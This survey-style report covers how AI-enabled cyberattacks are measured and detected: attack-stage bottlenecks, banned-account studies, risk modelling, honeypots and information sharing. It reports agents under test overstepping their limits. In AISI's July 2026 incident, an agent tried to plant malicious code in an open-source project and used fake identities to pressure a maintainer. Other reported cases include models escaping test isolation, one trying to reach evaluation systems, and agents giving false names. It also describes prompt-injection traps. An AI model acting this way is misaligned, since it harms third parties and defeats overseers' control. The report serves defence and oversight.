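|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing malicious code and files) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

These shares are rough. Without SolarWinds, the share for actions on objectives falls from 17.6% to 11.0%. The 10% threshold for a bottleneck is also low. If an attack's costs were spread evenly over seven stages, each stage would have about 14% and count as a bottleneck.

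Finally, the researchers selected 50 unpublished puzzles from an outside vendor's library to test the skills that the bottlenecks require. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, limited to 30 commands per puzzle, solved 11 of them. It solved both trivial puzzles, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time on tasks about avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on writing malware, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploitation. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at that time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale. They also thought that existing tests concentrated on exploitation and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access to a machine.

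Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. Gemini 3.1 Pro later gained some control on 16 of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws. The tasks and limits differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the newer model is probably far more capable at exploitation.

The test also didn't measure savings, which was the framework's own aim. The framework calls for measures such as the model's time on a task compared with a person's, but the reported scores are success rates on puzzles, which don't show how many hours the model would save an attacker.

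### Where a saving matters

Suppose an attack has five stages that take 2, 20, 5, 3 and 10 hours, for a total of 40 hours. If AI cuts the 20-hour stage by 90%, the attacker saves 18 hours, which is 45% of the total. The same cut to the 2-hour stage saves 1.8 hours, or 4.5%. A tester who can build only one set of tasks should aim it at the 20-hour stage, even if the 2-hour stage is easier to turn into a puzzle.

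Choosing tasks from records of real attacks can keep a test relevant after models learn to pass its original tasks. If models pass every task for the 20-hour stage but still can't do that stage in a realistic attack, the tester knows to write harder tasks for the same stage. Scores on the old and new tasks won't be directly comparable, but the new tasks will still measure something that matters to attackers. A tester who looks only for harder puzzles could end up measuring obscure skills that make up little of an attack.

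The bottleneck can also move. After the 90% saving, the attack takes 22 hours. The stage that used to take 20 hours now takes 2, or 9% of the total, which is below the 10% line. The 10-hour stage now makes up 45%, and the 3-hour stage has risen above the line to 14%. Testers therefore have to repeat the analysis as attackers adopt AI. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their set of typical attacks, which they compare to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation.

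Counting hours can still mislead, because attacks often fail. If the last stage of the original 40-hour attack works only one time in four, and each failure means starting again, a success takes 160 hours on average. Raising the success rate to one in two would halve that to 80 hours without making any stage faster, a larger proportional saving than the 90% cut to the longest stage. The Google experts estimated the cost of repeating attacks that had largely worked, so their figures probably understate the cost of failure.

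### Anthropic's map of malicious use

A later Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 observations of that activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attacker techniques. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 broad goals, and the observed activity covered all 14.

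Most of the attackers wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others. The demand for malware fits the Google experts' view that weaponization is the most expensive stage, although attackers may have asked for what the models already did well.

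How common a technique was among attackers was a poor guide to how dangerous its users were. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. The 54 accounts that used lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. The number of techniques an attacker used had a correlation of only 0.27 with the score, accounting for about 7% of the variation.

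The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise. The scores also depend partly on judgement, since Anthropic designed the scale and Claude graded the attackers' skill. The scoring gives extra weight to activities such as lateral movement, so the method itself may produce some of the link between lateral movement and risk.

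GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group whose spying campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, was the one account holder to receive the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. Its scaffold set it apart by letting Claude carry out most of the attack itself, including choosing what to probe next and using stolen credentials to move through a victim's network.

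All 13,873 observations fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but the catalogue had no identifiers for the behaviours that, according to Guru and colleagues, distinguish the highest-risk attackers: having an AI agent run the whole attack chain, choose its next move in real time, and act with no human involved. In June 2026, Anthropic was discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviours.

A suite with one task per ATT&CK technique could cover the whole catalogue without testing whether a model can combine techniques into an attack. Ranges such as The Last Ones do test this, which is a reason to keep funding them even though they are slow to build. Testers should also be wary of choosing tasks by how often a technique appears in the records, because that would produce a suite mostly about writing and hiding malware, with very little lateral movement.

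### Capability is only part of risk

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that no capability test can measure risk by itself, because risk also depends on how often attackers would use the capability and how much harm would follow. Attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little skill or helps them evade defences. The harm depends on who the attackers are, whether AI makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets people carry out attacks who could not do so before.

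Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models could write convincing phishing emails, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023. A separate industry count fell sharply after March 2023, which the group behind it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck. Fluent writing may even be the wrong skill to test because, according to one theory, scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply.

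They also wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered at least 90% of them, with accuracy ranging from 33% to 55%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate, because the answers would save some time for people who already had technical knowledge but would not let a novice carry out a whole attack.

Later evidence on phishing measures AI's capability but still doesn't show how much harm it has caused. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which automated AI phishing got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. It also reports that the industry count reached 1.13 million attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020.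 That comparison starts more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how much of the increase came from AI.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's chatbot study dated quickly. It covered people asking questions in a chat window, but 80% of the attackers in Anthropic's sample, which begins two months after the study appeared, used Claude Code, which can act as well as answer questions. This supports an objection, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss, that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so testers should track many of them as an early warning. They reply that researchers can't study everything and have to set priorities. That is a good reason to spend most, but not all, of a testing budget on capabilities that attackers are likely to use.

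### Turning the evidence into a probability

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to combine test results with evidence about attackers. They thought that DeepMind's seven attack types did not capture the full sequence of events, since phishing, for example, is only one step of an attack. They built nine fuller scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and estimated the harm in each as follows:

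expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

If AI raised each of these factors by 20%, the harm would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), although no single change would look dramatic.

Murray and colleagues then estimated how each factor would change with a model's scores on two test suites, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine human experts made the estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts made them for all nine scenarios. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

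Their method also has the weaknesses of the test suites it uses. For lack of better tests, they used hacking tasks even to estimate how well AI would help with social engineering. Cybench is now saturated, so the estimates that depend on it could not rise for a stronger model.

Murray and colleagues connected their factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each one depends on the variables that lead into it. New evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. Jackson and colleagues propose using such networks to set risk thresholds. Developers' current thresholds are mostly yes-or-no lines described in vague terms. With a network, a developer could instead state the probability that the risk has become intolerable and revise it as evidence arrives.

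Here is how a very small network might work, with invented numbers. Before testing, a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model can reliably do a costly stage of an attack. A capable model would pass the test 90% of the time, and an incapable one 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is capable rises to 66%:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66

A second variable is whether attackers will adopt the model for that stage. If the chance of adoption is 50% for a capable model and 5% for an incapable one, the test result raises the overall chance from about 19% to 35%.

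The answer depends heavily on inputs that are hard to measure. If an incapable model would pass the test 50% of the time instead of 20%, the same result would raise the chance that the model is capable only to 44%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn test results into probabilities. They also warn that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that security firms may exaggerate threats to sell products, and that someone would have to keep revising the network's numbers and structure. They offer only an illustrative network for phishing. They note that even a good network could not settle how much risk is intolerable, which is a question for society.

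### Attacks that nobody has tried yet

The main weakness of using past attacks to choose tests is that a stronger model may make new attacks possible. The small network above shows how relying on past evidence could mislead. Suppose investigators look for attackers using the model and find none. If they would miss real use 40% of the time, and would correctly find nothing 95% of the time when there was no use, the chance of adoption falls from 35% back to 18%. That drop is reasonable for a model that attackers have had for some time, but not for an unreleased one.

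Records also leave out attacks that would have taken too much work to attempt. An attack might take 10,000 hours, of which 9,900 go into finding one obscure flaw. If nobody thinks it worth the effort, it will never appear in the data. A model that cut the search by 99% would reduce the whole attack to 199 hours, and it might then become common. DeepMind's method guards against this to some extent, because it favours attacks that AI could help with and includes zero-days. But the Google experts estimated the effort required only for attacks that someone had already thought worth carrying out.

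The group GTG-1002 used techniques that were already in ATT&CK, so a suite based on older attacks could have covered the individual skills it needed. The same suite could easily have missed the danger of an AI agent combining those skills with little human help. This is only one case, but it suggests that past attacks are a better guide to which skills matter than to what a stronger model will do with them.

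Testers could reduce the gap by asking experts which attacks nobody attempts, and which stage rules them out. The resulting tasks would not be based on records of real attacks, and some would probably prove irrelevant. But they could matter most when a developer is deciding whether to release a model and has to judge what attackers might do with abilities they have never had. For routine tests of models similar to those already in use, the money is better spent on the known bottlenecks.

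## Detecting AI use in attacks: proposals to fund new threat-intelligence methods

Records of real attacks can guide the choice of tests only as long as someone can collect them. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a June 2026 essay, argues that evidence on how attackers use AI is already thin and may soon shrink, especially for the most sophisticated attackers. It recommends that governments and philanthropic funders pay for new ways of collecting this evidence.

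### Six sources of evidence

The essay discusses six sources. These are its author's judgements, in shortened form:

| Source | What it shows | Who holds it | Why it may fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What models can do under controlled conditions | Governments, AI developers, testing firms | Models outgrow the tests, and testers may keep results private |
| Defensive use | How well AI finds flaws in real software and networks | Security firms, AI developers, network owners | Commercial interests restrict and shape what they publish |
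| Open-source attack tools | Attackers' methods, and a minimum level of what they can do | Anyone | Makers may withhold or sell their tools |
| Underground forums | What criminals buy, want and think of AI | Researchers and firms that monitor the forums | Criminals may move to private channels |
| Incident forensics | Whether and how a particular attack used AI | Victims and the firms they hire | Attackers and their models may get better at hiding traces |
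| Usage logs | What attackers asked a model to do | Model providers | Attackers may run models themselves |

The author was more optimistic about tracking AI capability than about tracking its use in real attacks, and expected researchers to find ways to test stronger models. AISI's experience with Zero Energy suggests that such testing will at least be expensive.

The essay named HexStrike-AI and CyberStrikeAI as open-source tools that criminals use, and later reporting supports this. On 1 December 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had seen attackers using both, along with ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*. The essay also cites a study of forum discussions from January to July 2025, which found criminals generally sceptical of AI's usefulness, but the author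 thinks the study is probably out of date.

Forensic investigators have uncovered AI use in some cases, but they relied on unusual access. The security firm Gambit Security recovered an attacker's instructions to Claude Code after getting into the attacker's private servers. Check Point Research reconstructed how someone had used AI to write the VoidLink malware by monitoring the developer's infrastructure. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team identified the model DeepSeek and the scaffold Hermes Agent from files the attacker had accidentally exposed. Most victims have only the traces on their own machines, so these cases provide little evidence of how often an ordinary investigation could detect AI.

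Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a study of 832 banned accounts, supports the author's view that usage logs give the most detailed picture. But even the best logs have limits. Anthropic included only the banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the sample can show what some attackers did, but not how common each kind of misuse was. The Google records that DeepMind used to choose its tests also come from a company that decides what outsiders see.

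A provider's logs also cover only its own models. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, points out that Anthropic caught the 2025 Chinese campaign only because the attackers used its platform. The article, first published in Lawfare, adds that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities or conventional methods.

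### When attackers run their own models

When attackers run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer gets no usage logs. According to the essay, attackers will probably move to open-weight models if these become about as cost-effective as closed ones, if safeguards on closed models become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best model.

AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as those the best closed model can handle, and a model seven months behind about 36% as long. An attacker who chose an open-weight model for privacy would accept this gap in capability. The gap may be smaller in practice, because a released closed model refuses some of the attacker's requests.

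The lag also limits how long a warning from the logs stays useful. If a provider sees attackers use a new capability in January, open-weight models might match it between May and August. Defenders would have a few months to prepare before other attackers could use the capability without a provider seeing it.

A provider could easily mistake attackers' move to private models for a fall in misuse. If 400 of the 1,000 attackers using its model switched, the provider would ban fewer accounts. If the most skilled attackers left first, those who remained would also look less dangerous. Anthropic's data show no sign of this up to March 2026, since the share of accounts it rated medium risk or higher rose over the year. But those data end before the release of GLM-5.2 in June.

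Attackers can also use somebody else's model. Symantec disguised a honeypot, a decoy that records what attackers do, as an unprotected AI service. It captured the full instructions of an attack agent whose operators thought they had found a working model, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). The instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. By hijacking models, the operators pass the cost to the owner, stay anonymous and avoid account bans. If they use a stolen key to a commercial model, the provider may still have a record of the requests, but under the victim's name.

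The decoy gave Symantec evidence similar to a provider's logs. It received more than 127,000 outside requests, though most were only scans, attempts to use stolen keys, or searches for exposed files. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec didn't say how many attackers were behind the requests or how many victims the agent had compromised. The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so it recorded what the operators wanted the agent to do but not whether the agent could do it.

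### Forensic signs of AI

The essay proposes funding forensic tools that recognise AI involvement from the traces an attack leaves. Some malware contacts a language model while it runs. LAMEHUG, for example, prompts one to write new code during the attack. Other malware contains signs that a coding agent helped write it. System logs may also show commands arriving faster than any person could type.

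A fast response suggests that no person is typing, but speed alone can't distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary attack script. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) found that their test AI agents typically responded within 1.7 seconds, as did most of the automated attackers they saw online.

The order and wording of commands may be more informative. Pasquini and colleagues cite a system called Trace, which identified the model family behind an attack from its shell commands in 98% of sessions. That result covers only seven models in a single scenario, and Trace had been trained on similar sessions. A useful forensic tool would need many more examples in which researchers know who or what carried out the attack. Cyber evaluations already produce such examples. AISI, for instance, knows which model made each attempt on its ranges. Its logs could help train a detector if researchers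 also collected attacks by people and ordinary scripts.

The security firm ReliaQuest argues that defenders should concentrate on catching attacks that are now faster and more convincing, whether or not AI is involved. It advises against looking for signs of AI at all, because attackers will change their prompts and tools and remove the obvious traces. This is sensible advice for a company trying to stop a break-in, but a government deciding whether a particular model needs stronger safeguards has to know whether that model made attacks possible.

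### Eight suspects in eight million attempts

Reworr and Volkov, of Palisade Research, ran one of the first honeypots meant to catch AI agents. They modified an existing decoy for SSH, a common way to log in to a computer remotely, and put it on ten internet addresses in various countries. They gave some of the addresses names that sounded like sensitive government systems and listed the decoys on search engines that hackers use.

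The decoy hid instructions to language models in its login message, files and replies to commands. This is a form of prompt injection, which uses text that a model reads while working to change what it does. A typical instruction was to enter an unusual command before continuing, which an AI agent might do but an ordinary script would not. A visitor that obeyed then received a request to reveal its original instructions.

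The hidden instructions filtered out scripts, but a curious person might follow them, so the researchers also measured response times to filter out people. A visitor had to pass both tests to count as a confirmed agent.

In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempted interactions and eight potential AI agents. In one session, the visitor had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and passed both tests, although it didn't reveal its original instructions. In another, the visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands, so it was probably a person playing along.

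Eight in eight million, or about one in a million, is a share of attempts rather than attackers, and one attacker can make thousands of attempts. The decoy would also have missed any agent that ignored the hidden instructions. The study covered only public SSH servers and autonomous agents, so it could not detect people who used AI to write malware or plan an attack. This kind of decoy rarely detected AI agents at the time, but the study can't establish how rare they were.

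Its method also works less well now. Pasquini and colleagues found prompt injection unreliable against recent models such as Claude Opus 5, and warn that it immediately alerts the agent to a trap. The security firm NebuSec tried direct prompt injection on ARTEX eight times and failed every time, according to the Japanese report *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* from @IT.

### False alarms

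When AI agents are rare, even an accurate detector will mostly flag other visitors. Suppose 10,000 visitors reach a honeypot and 0.5% of them, or 50, are AI agents. The detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 45 agents and wrongly flag about 100 others, so only about 31% of its alarms would be right:

45 / (45 + 99.5) = 0.31

A researcher who counted every alarm as an agent would report that 1.4% of visitors were agents, almost three times the true share. It is possible to correct for this if the detector's error rates are known:

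true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the right error rates, the formula gives 0.5%. But if the researcher thought the false-alarm rate was 1.2% when it was actually 1%, the same alarms would give an estimate of about 0.28%. Funders who want reliable statistics therefore need to pay to measure the false-alarm rate carefully, which requires a large sample of visitors known not to be AI agents.

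Adding a second test can make alarms much more reliable. If it had the same error rates as the original detector and made its mistakes independently, about 98% of the visitors flagged by both would be AI agents, although the two together would catch only 81% of the agents. The original detector's alarms would also become more reliable as agents became more common, with about 83% of them correct if agents made up 5% of visitors.

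### Traps that identify the model

Pasquini and colleagues designed decoys that don't depend on prompt injection. Each offers something an attacker wants, such as login credentials, and makes the visitor supply revealing information to get it. One decoy is a server that won't open a session until the visitor names the model it is using. The visitor must then submit several pieces of writing, such as a risk assessment, to get the credentials.

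The agents often give false names even when nobody tells them to. In 32% of runs, the agent gave at least one, usually the name of an older, well-known model. The researchers therefore ignore any name on a list of commonly borrowed ones and accept the first plausible name that remains. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

If the agent gives no usable name, a program compares short sequences of letters in its writing with samples from known models. This comparison identified the correct model only 36% to 54% of the time across 15 models, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The combined method was right 90% to 92% of the time, even on scaffolds or tasks it had not seen in training.

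Most of that accuracy depends on attackers not knowing about the trap. When the researchers told six models to give a particular false name, the models did so in 92% of runs. The accuracy of the combined method fell from 95% to 8%, because it accepts any plausible name. The accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%, but the program already had samples from the same models, scaffolds and task, so an attacker using an unfamiliar model would be harder to identify.

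The team also built a trap to identify the scaffold, for example by delaying a reply and recording how long the agent waited. It identified the correct scaffold out of four in 92% of runs. Software settings like these are probably harder for a model to disguise than its name, although the attacker could change the settings.

All the visitors in these experiments were AI agents, so the results show how well the traps can tell one model from another, but not how often they would mistake a person or an ordinary script for an AI agent. A funder would still need that false-alarm rate to estimate how common AI attacks are.

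Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI attack tool that identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% of the time without that help. They call deception a "depreciating asset" because publicity makes each trick less effective. They also built an AI pipeline to design and test new traps. Honeypots therefore need continuing funds for the same reason test suites do. Within a year or two, attackers could learn to avoid even a good trap built with a single grant.

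Some decoys also attack the attacker. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky showed that a decoy could lead an AI agent to run untrusted code, which might give the defender access to the attacker's systems. NebuSec's decoys did this to ARTEX in 33 of 36 laboratory tests. The firm has run them publicly since 15 November 2026 and has reported five verified sessions, two involving ARTEX. Such access could reveal much more than a passive decoy, but Pasquini and colleagues note that it could count as hacking back, which makes it unsuitable for general use. A public funder would have particular reason to avoid it, because the machine accessed may belong to another victim.

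### Who would pay

The essay recommends support for AI-specific forensics from DARPA and IARPA (which fund research for the US military and intelligence agencies), CISA, and philanthropic foundations. It gives no budget and doesn't divide the work among them.

Funders of new detection methods would probably want different things. DARPA and IARPA can support risky technical research, but might restrict the results if they revealed how to catch foreign attackers. CISA needs tools it can use in its own warnings. A foundation could insist on publication, which would help independent researchers but also show attackers what to hide. None of these funders could make a private company hand over its incident records by paying for research.

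One fairly concrete option is to fund a larger honeypot network. Researchers would need to observe roughly 400 AI agents to estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share behave in a certain way. At Reworr and Volkov's rate of eight agents in three months from ten addresses, that would take about 500 addresses over the same period, if sightings rose in proportion to addresses. Agents are probably more common now, so fewer addresses might be enough. But the network would still need several kinds of decoy, because one that imitates only SSH servers can't show what agents do on other kinds of system.

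The FBI's Countershift campaign runs for 90 days from 30 November 2026 and involves all 55 of the bureau's field offices. It advises companies and local governments on matters such as responding to automated intrusions. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* says it also encourages organisations to build relationships with the FBI and report suspected intrusions promptly. The campaign could therefore produce more incident records, but neither MeriTalk nor Infosecurity Magazine mentions any money for detection research.

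The campaign followed an FBI warning that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, and in some cases had gained privileged access less than three hours after targeting an organisation. CyberScoop reports that the FBI's annual report on digital crime now has a section with figures on AI-enabled attacks. Those figures can include only attacks in which someone recognised the use of AI, so better forensics could raise them even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

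### A shared exchange

The essay also proposes that governments found an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, which would combine threat signals from model providers, cloud platforms and other companies whose systems AI agents use. It would follow the example of the Global Signal Exchange, which pools signals about online scams. The new exchange would operate in the public interest and could spot attacks that a single company would miss, such as those split between several providers' models.

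Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and three companies each notice a sign that is 20 times as common among attackers as among other users. Any one sign would raise the chance that the user is an attacker to only about 2%. If the signs were independent and all three companies knew they were looking at the same person, the chance would rise to about 89%. Establishing that it is the same person is the hard part, because the companies would have to share something that links the accounts, such as an internet address or payment details. Sharing this creates privacy problems and gives attackers a reason to use a different identity with each company.

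The closest official plan is the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for in 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned the center to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said the center was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

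Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, published plans in August 2026 for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The government already has a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, but Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says its purpose is to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws that AI finds.

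| Body | Main contributors | What they would share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange | Model providers, cloud platforms, agent infrastructure firms | Signs of attacks involving AI agents | Proposed, June 2026 |
| AI-ISAC | Critical infrastructure sectors | AI-security threats | Under discussion, February 2026 |
| SAFE | Technology organisations | AI security incidents and near misses | Draft proposal, August 2026 |
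| Gold Eagle | AI developers, infrastructure operators | Software flaws found by AI | Operating, 2026 |

SAFE is the closest match to the exchange described in the essay, and its draft would prevent any single vendor from controlling the findings. But much of its purpose is to learn from the failures of AI systems that companies run themselves, and it could do that very well without collecting the evidence needed to trace criminals across several model providers.

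### Obstacles to sharing

Companies have commercial reasons to keep this information private. Incident-response firms sell their knowledge of attackers, and victims worry about their reputations. A model provider that reports misuse shows that its monitoring works, but also that criminals found its product useful. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic notified authorities and industry partners and shared information "where appropriate", according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. An exchange would need clearer rules about what its members must share.

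Victims have even less incentive to report. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. If investigators recognised AI use in half the reported cases where it occurred, official records would capture only about 7.5% of AI-enabled attacks. Better detection alone could raise that share to 15% at most, while full reporting alone would raise it to 50%. Funding forensic research without improving reporting would therefore leave most AI-enabled attacks out of official records.

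A US law passed in 2022 requires critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. But ExecutiveGov reported that the administration delayed the rules needed to enforce it until May 2026. In November 2026, a US AI task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Even mandatory reporting would help only if victims could tell that an attack had involved AI.

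Companies that do share may face legal trouble. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them some protection, but Congress has kept extending it for short periods. In February, FDD (2026), a US think tank, called for a long-term renewal, and the law was again close to expiring in November. The Department of Homeland Security has also set up a council, ANCHOR-CI, for discussions with infrastructure companies. It lacks the liability protections of the council it replaced, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to say less in these meetings.

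A new exchange would also compete for attention with many existing groups. CISA (2025) published a guide to voluntary sharing of incidents involving AI systems, and eight telecom companies formed their own sharing centre in 2026, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group*. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposed another, an AI threat fusion centre. Each one asks for staff time from the same companies, and an attack reported to several groups could easily look like several attacks.

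A cheaper first step would be to add a few standard questions to the reports that existing bodies collect, asking whether the victim suspects AI was used, on what evidence, and which model or tool. The answers would often be wrong or missing, but funders could use them to see which kinds of evidence investigators lack. These questions would not replace the essay's exchange, because victims rarely see what an attacker asked a model to do.

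## Keeping realistic tests contained: the July 2026 incident at the UK institute

The more closely a cyber evaluation resembles a real attack, the more harm a model can do if it strays outside the test. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing on its cyber ranges acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months.

### Ten runs out of 122

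The incident happened during AISI's July comparison of two cyber ranges, which it ran with the models' safeguards turned off and internet access turned on. The agents worked on virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. None of them tried to break out of the virtual machines, and they didn't need to, because AISI had provided the internet connection they used.

AISI found 19 actions across 10 runs that went beyond the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

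Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. One agent's conduct may therefore have encouraged the next one's.

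The activity began on 25 July and went undetected until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

### Why the agents went out of bounds

AISI had given agents internet access so they could download tools, and it didn't expect them to use it against people. It had no system designed to monitor the evaluation in real time. In some runs, the configuration error put the intended entry point out of bounds, which made the range look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

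The instructions set no explicit limits on internet use. According to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, one prompt told the model to carry out a penetration test (an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses) on three connected environments and retrieve the final flag. The prompts did not forbid social engineering (manipulating people) or urge caution around real humans. AISI had not thought this necessary, partly because the developers had trained these models to follow rules of conduct. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, told the outlet that the models had gone well beyond the assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition. He thought a better prompt might have prevented this particular deception, but no prompt could rule out every misreading.

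Later experiments support his doubts about relying on prompts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put the model into simulated copies of the original test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

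Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the transcript in its own analysis. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point, so it is consistent with the much lower share of Mythos 5's original runs that went wrong.

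In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. On 12 November 2026, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* for organisations that test models' cyber capabilities. It similarly cautions them against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

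AISI had already seen a warning sign in its own tests. On 21 July, four days before the activity began, it published a study of cheating in its cyber tests. In that study, a configuration error had made one task impossible, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. Some of the July runs also combined internet access with a task that seemed impossible. AISI has acknowledged that it did not revisit its decision on internet access quickly enough as models improved.

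### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, OpenAI had tried to isolate the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, but its models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the proxy that supplied them with software packages. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from an outside firm's test environment. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) notes that this environment was connected to the internet, although the prompt described it as an offline simulation.

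No single fix would have prevented all of these failures. Clearer instructions might have helped at AISI, but would not have fixed the flaw in OpenAI's proxy. A stronger proxy would not have helped Anthropic, whose testers didn't know they had a connection to guard.

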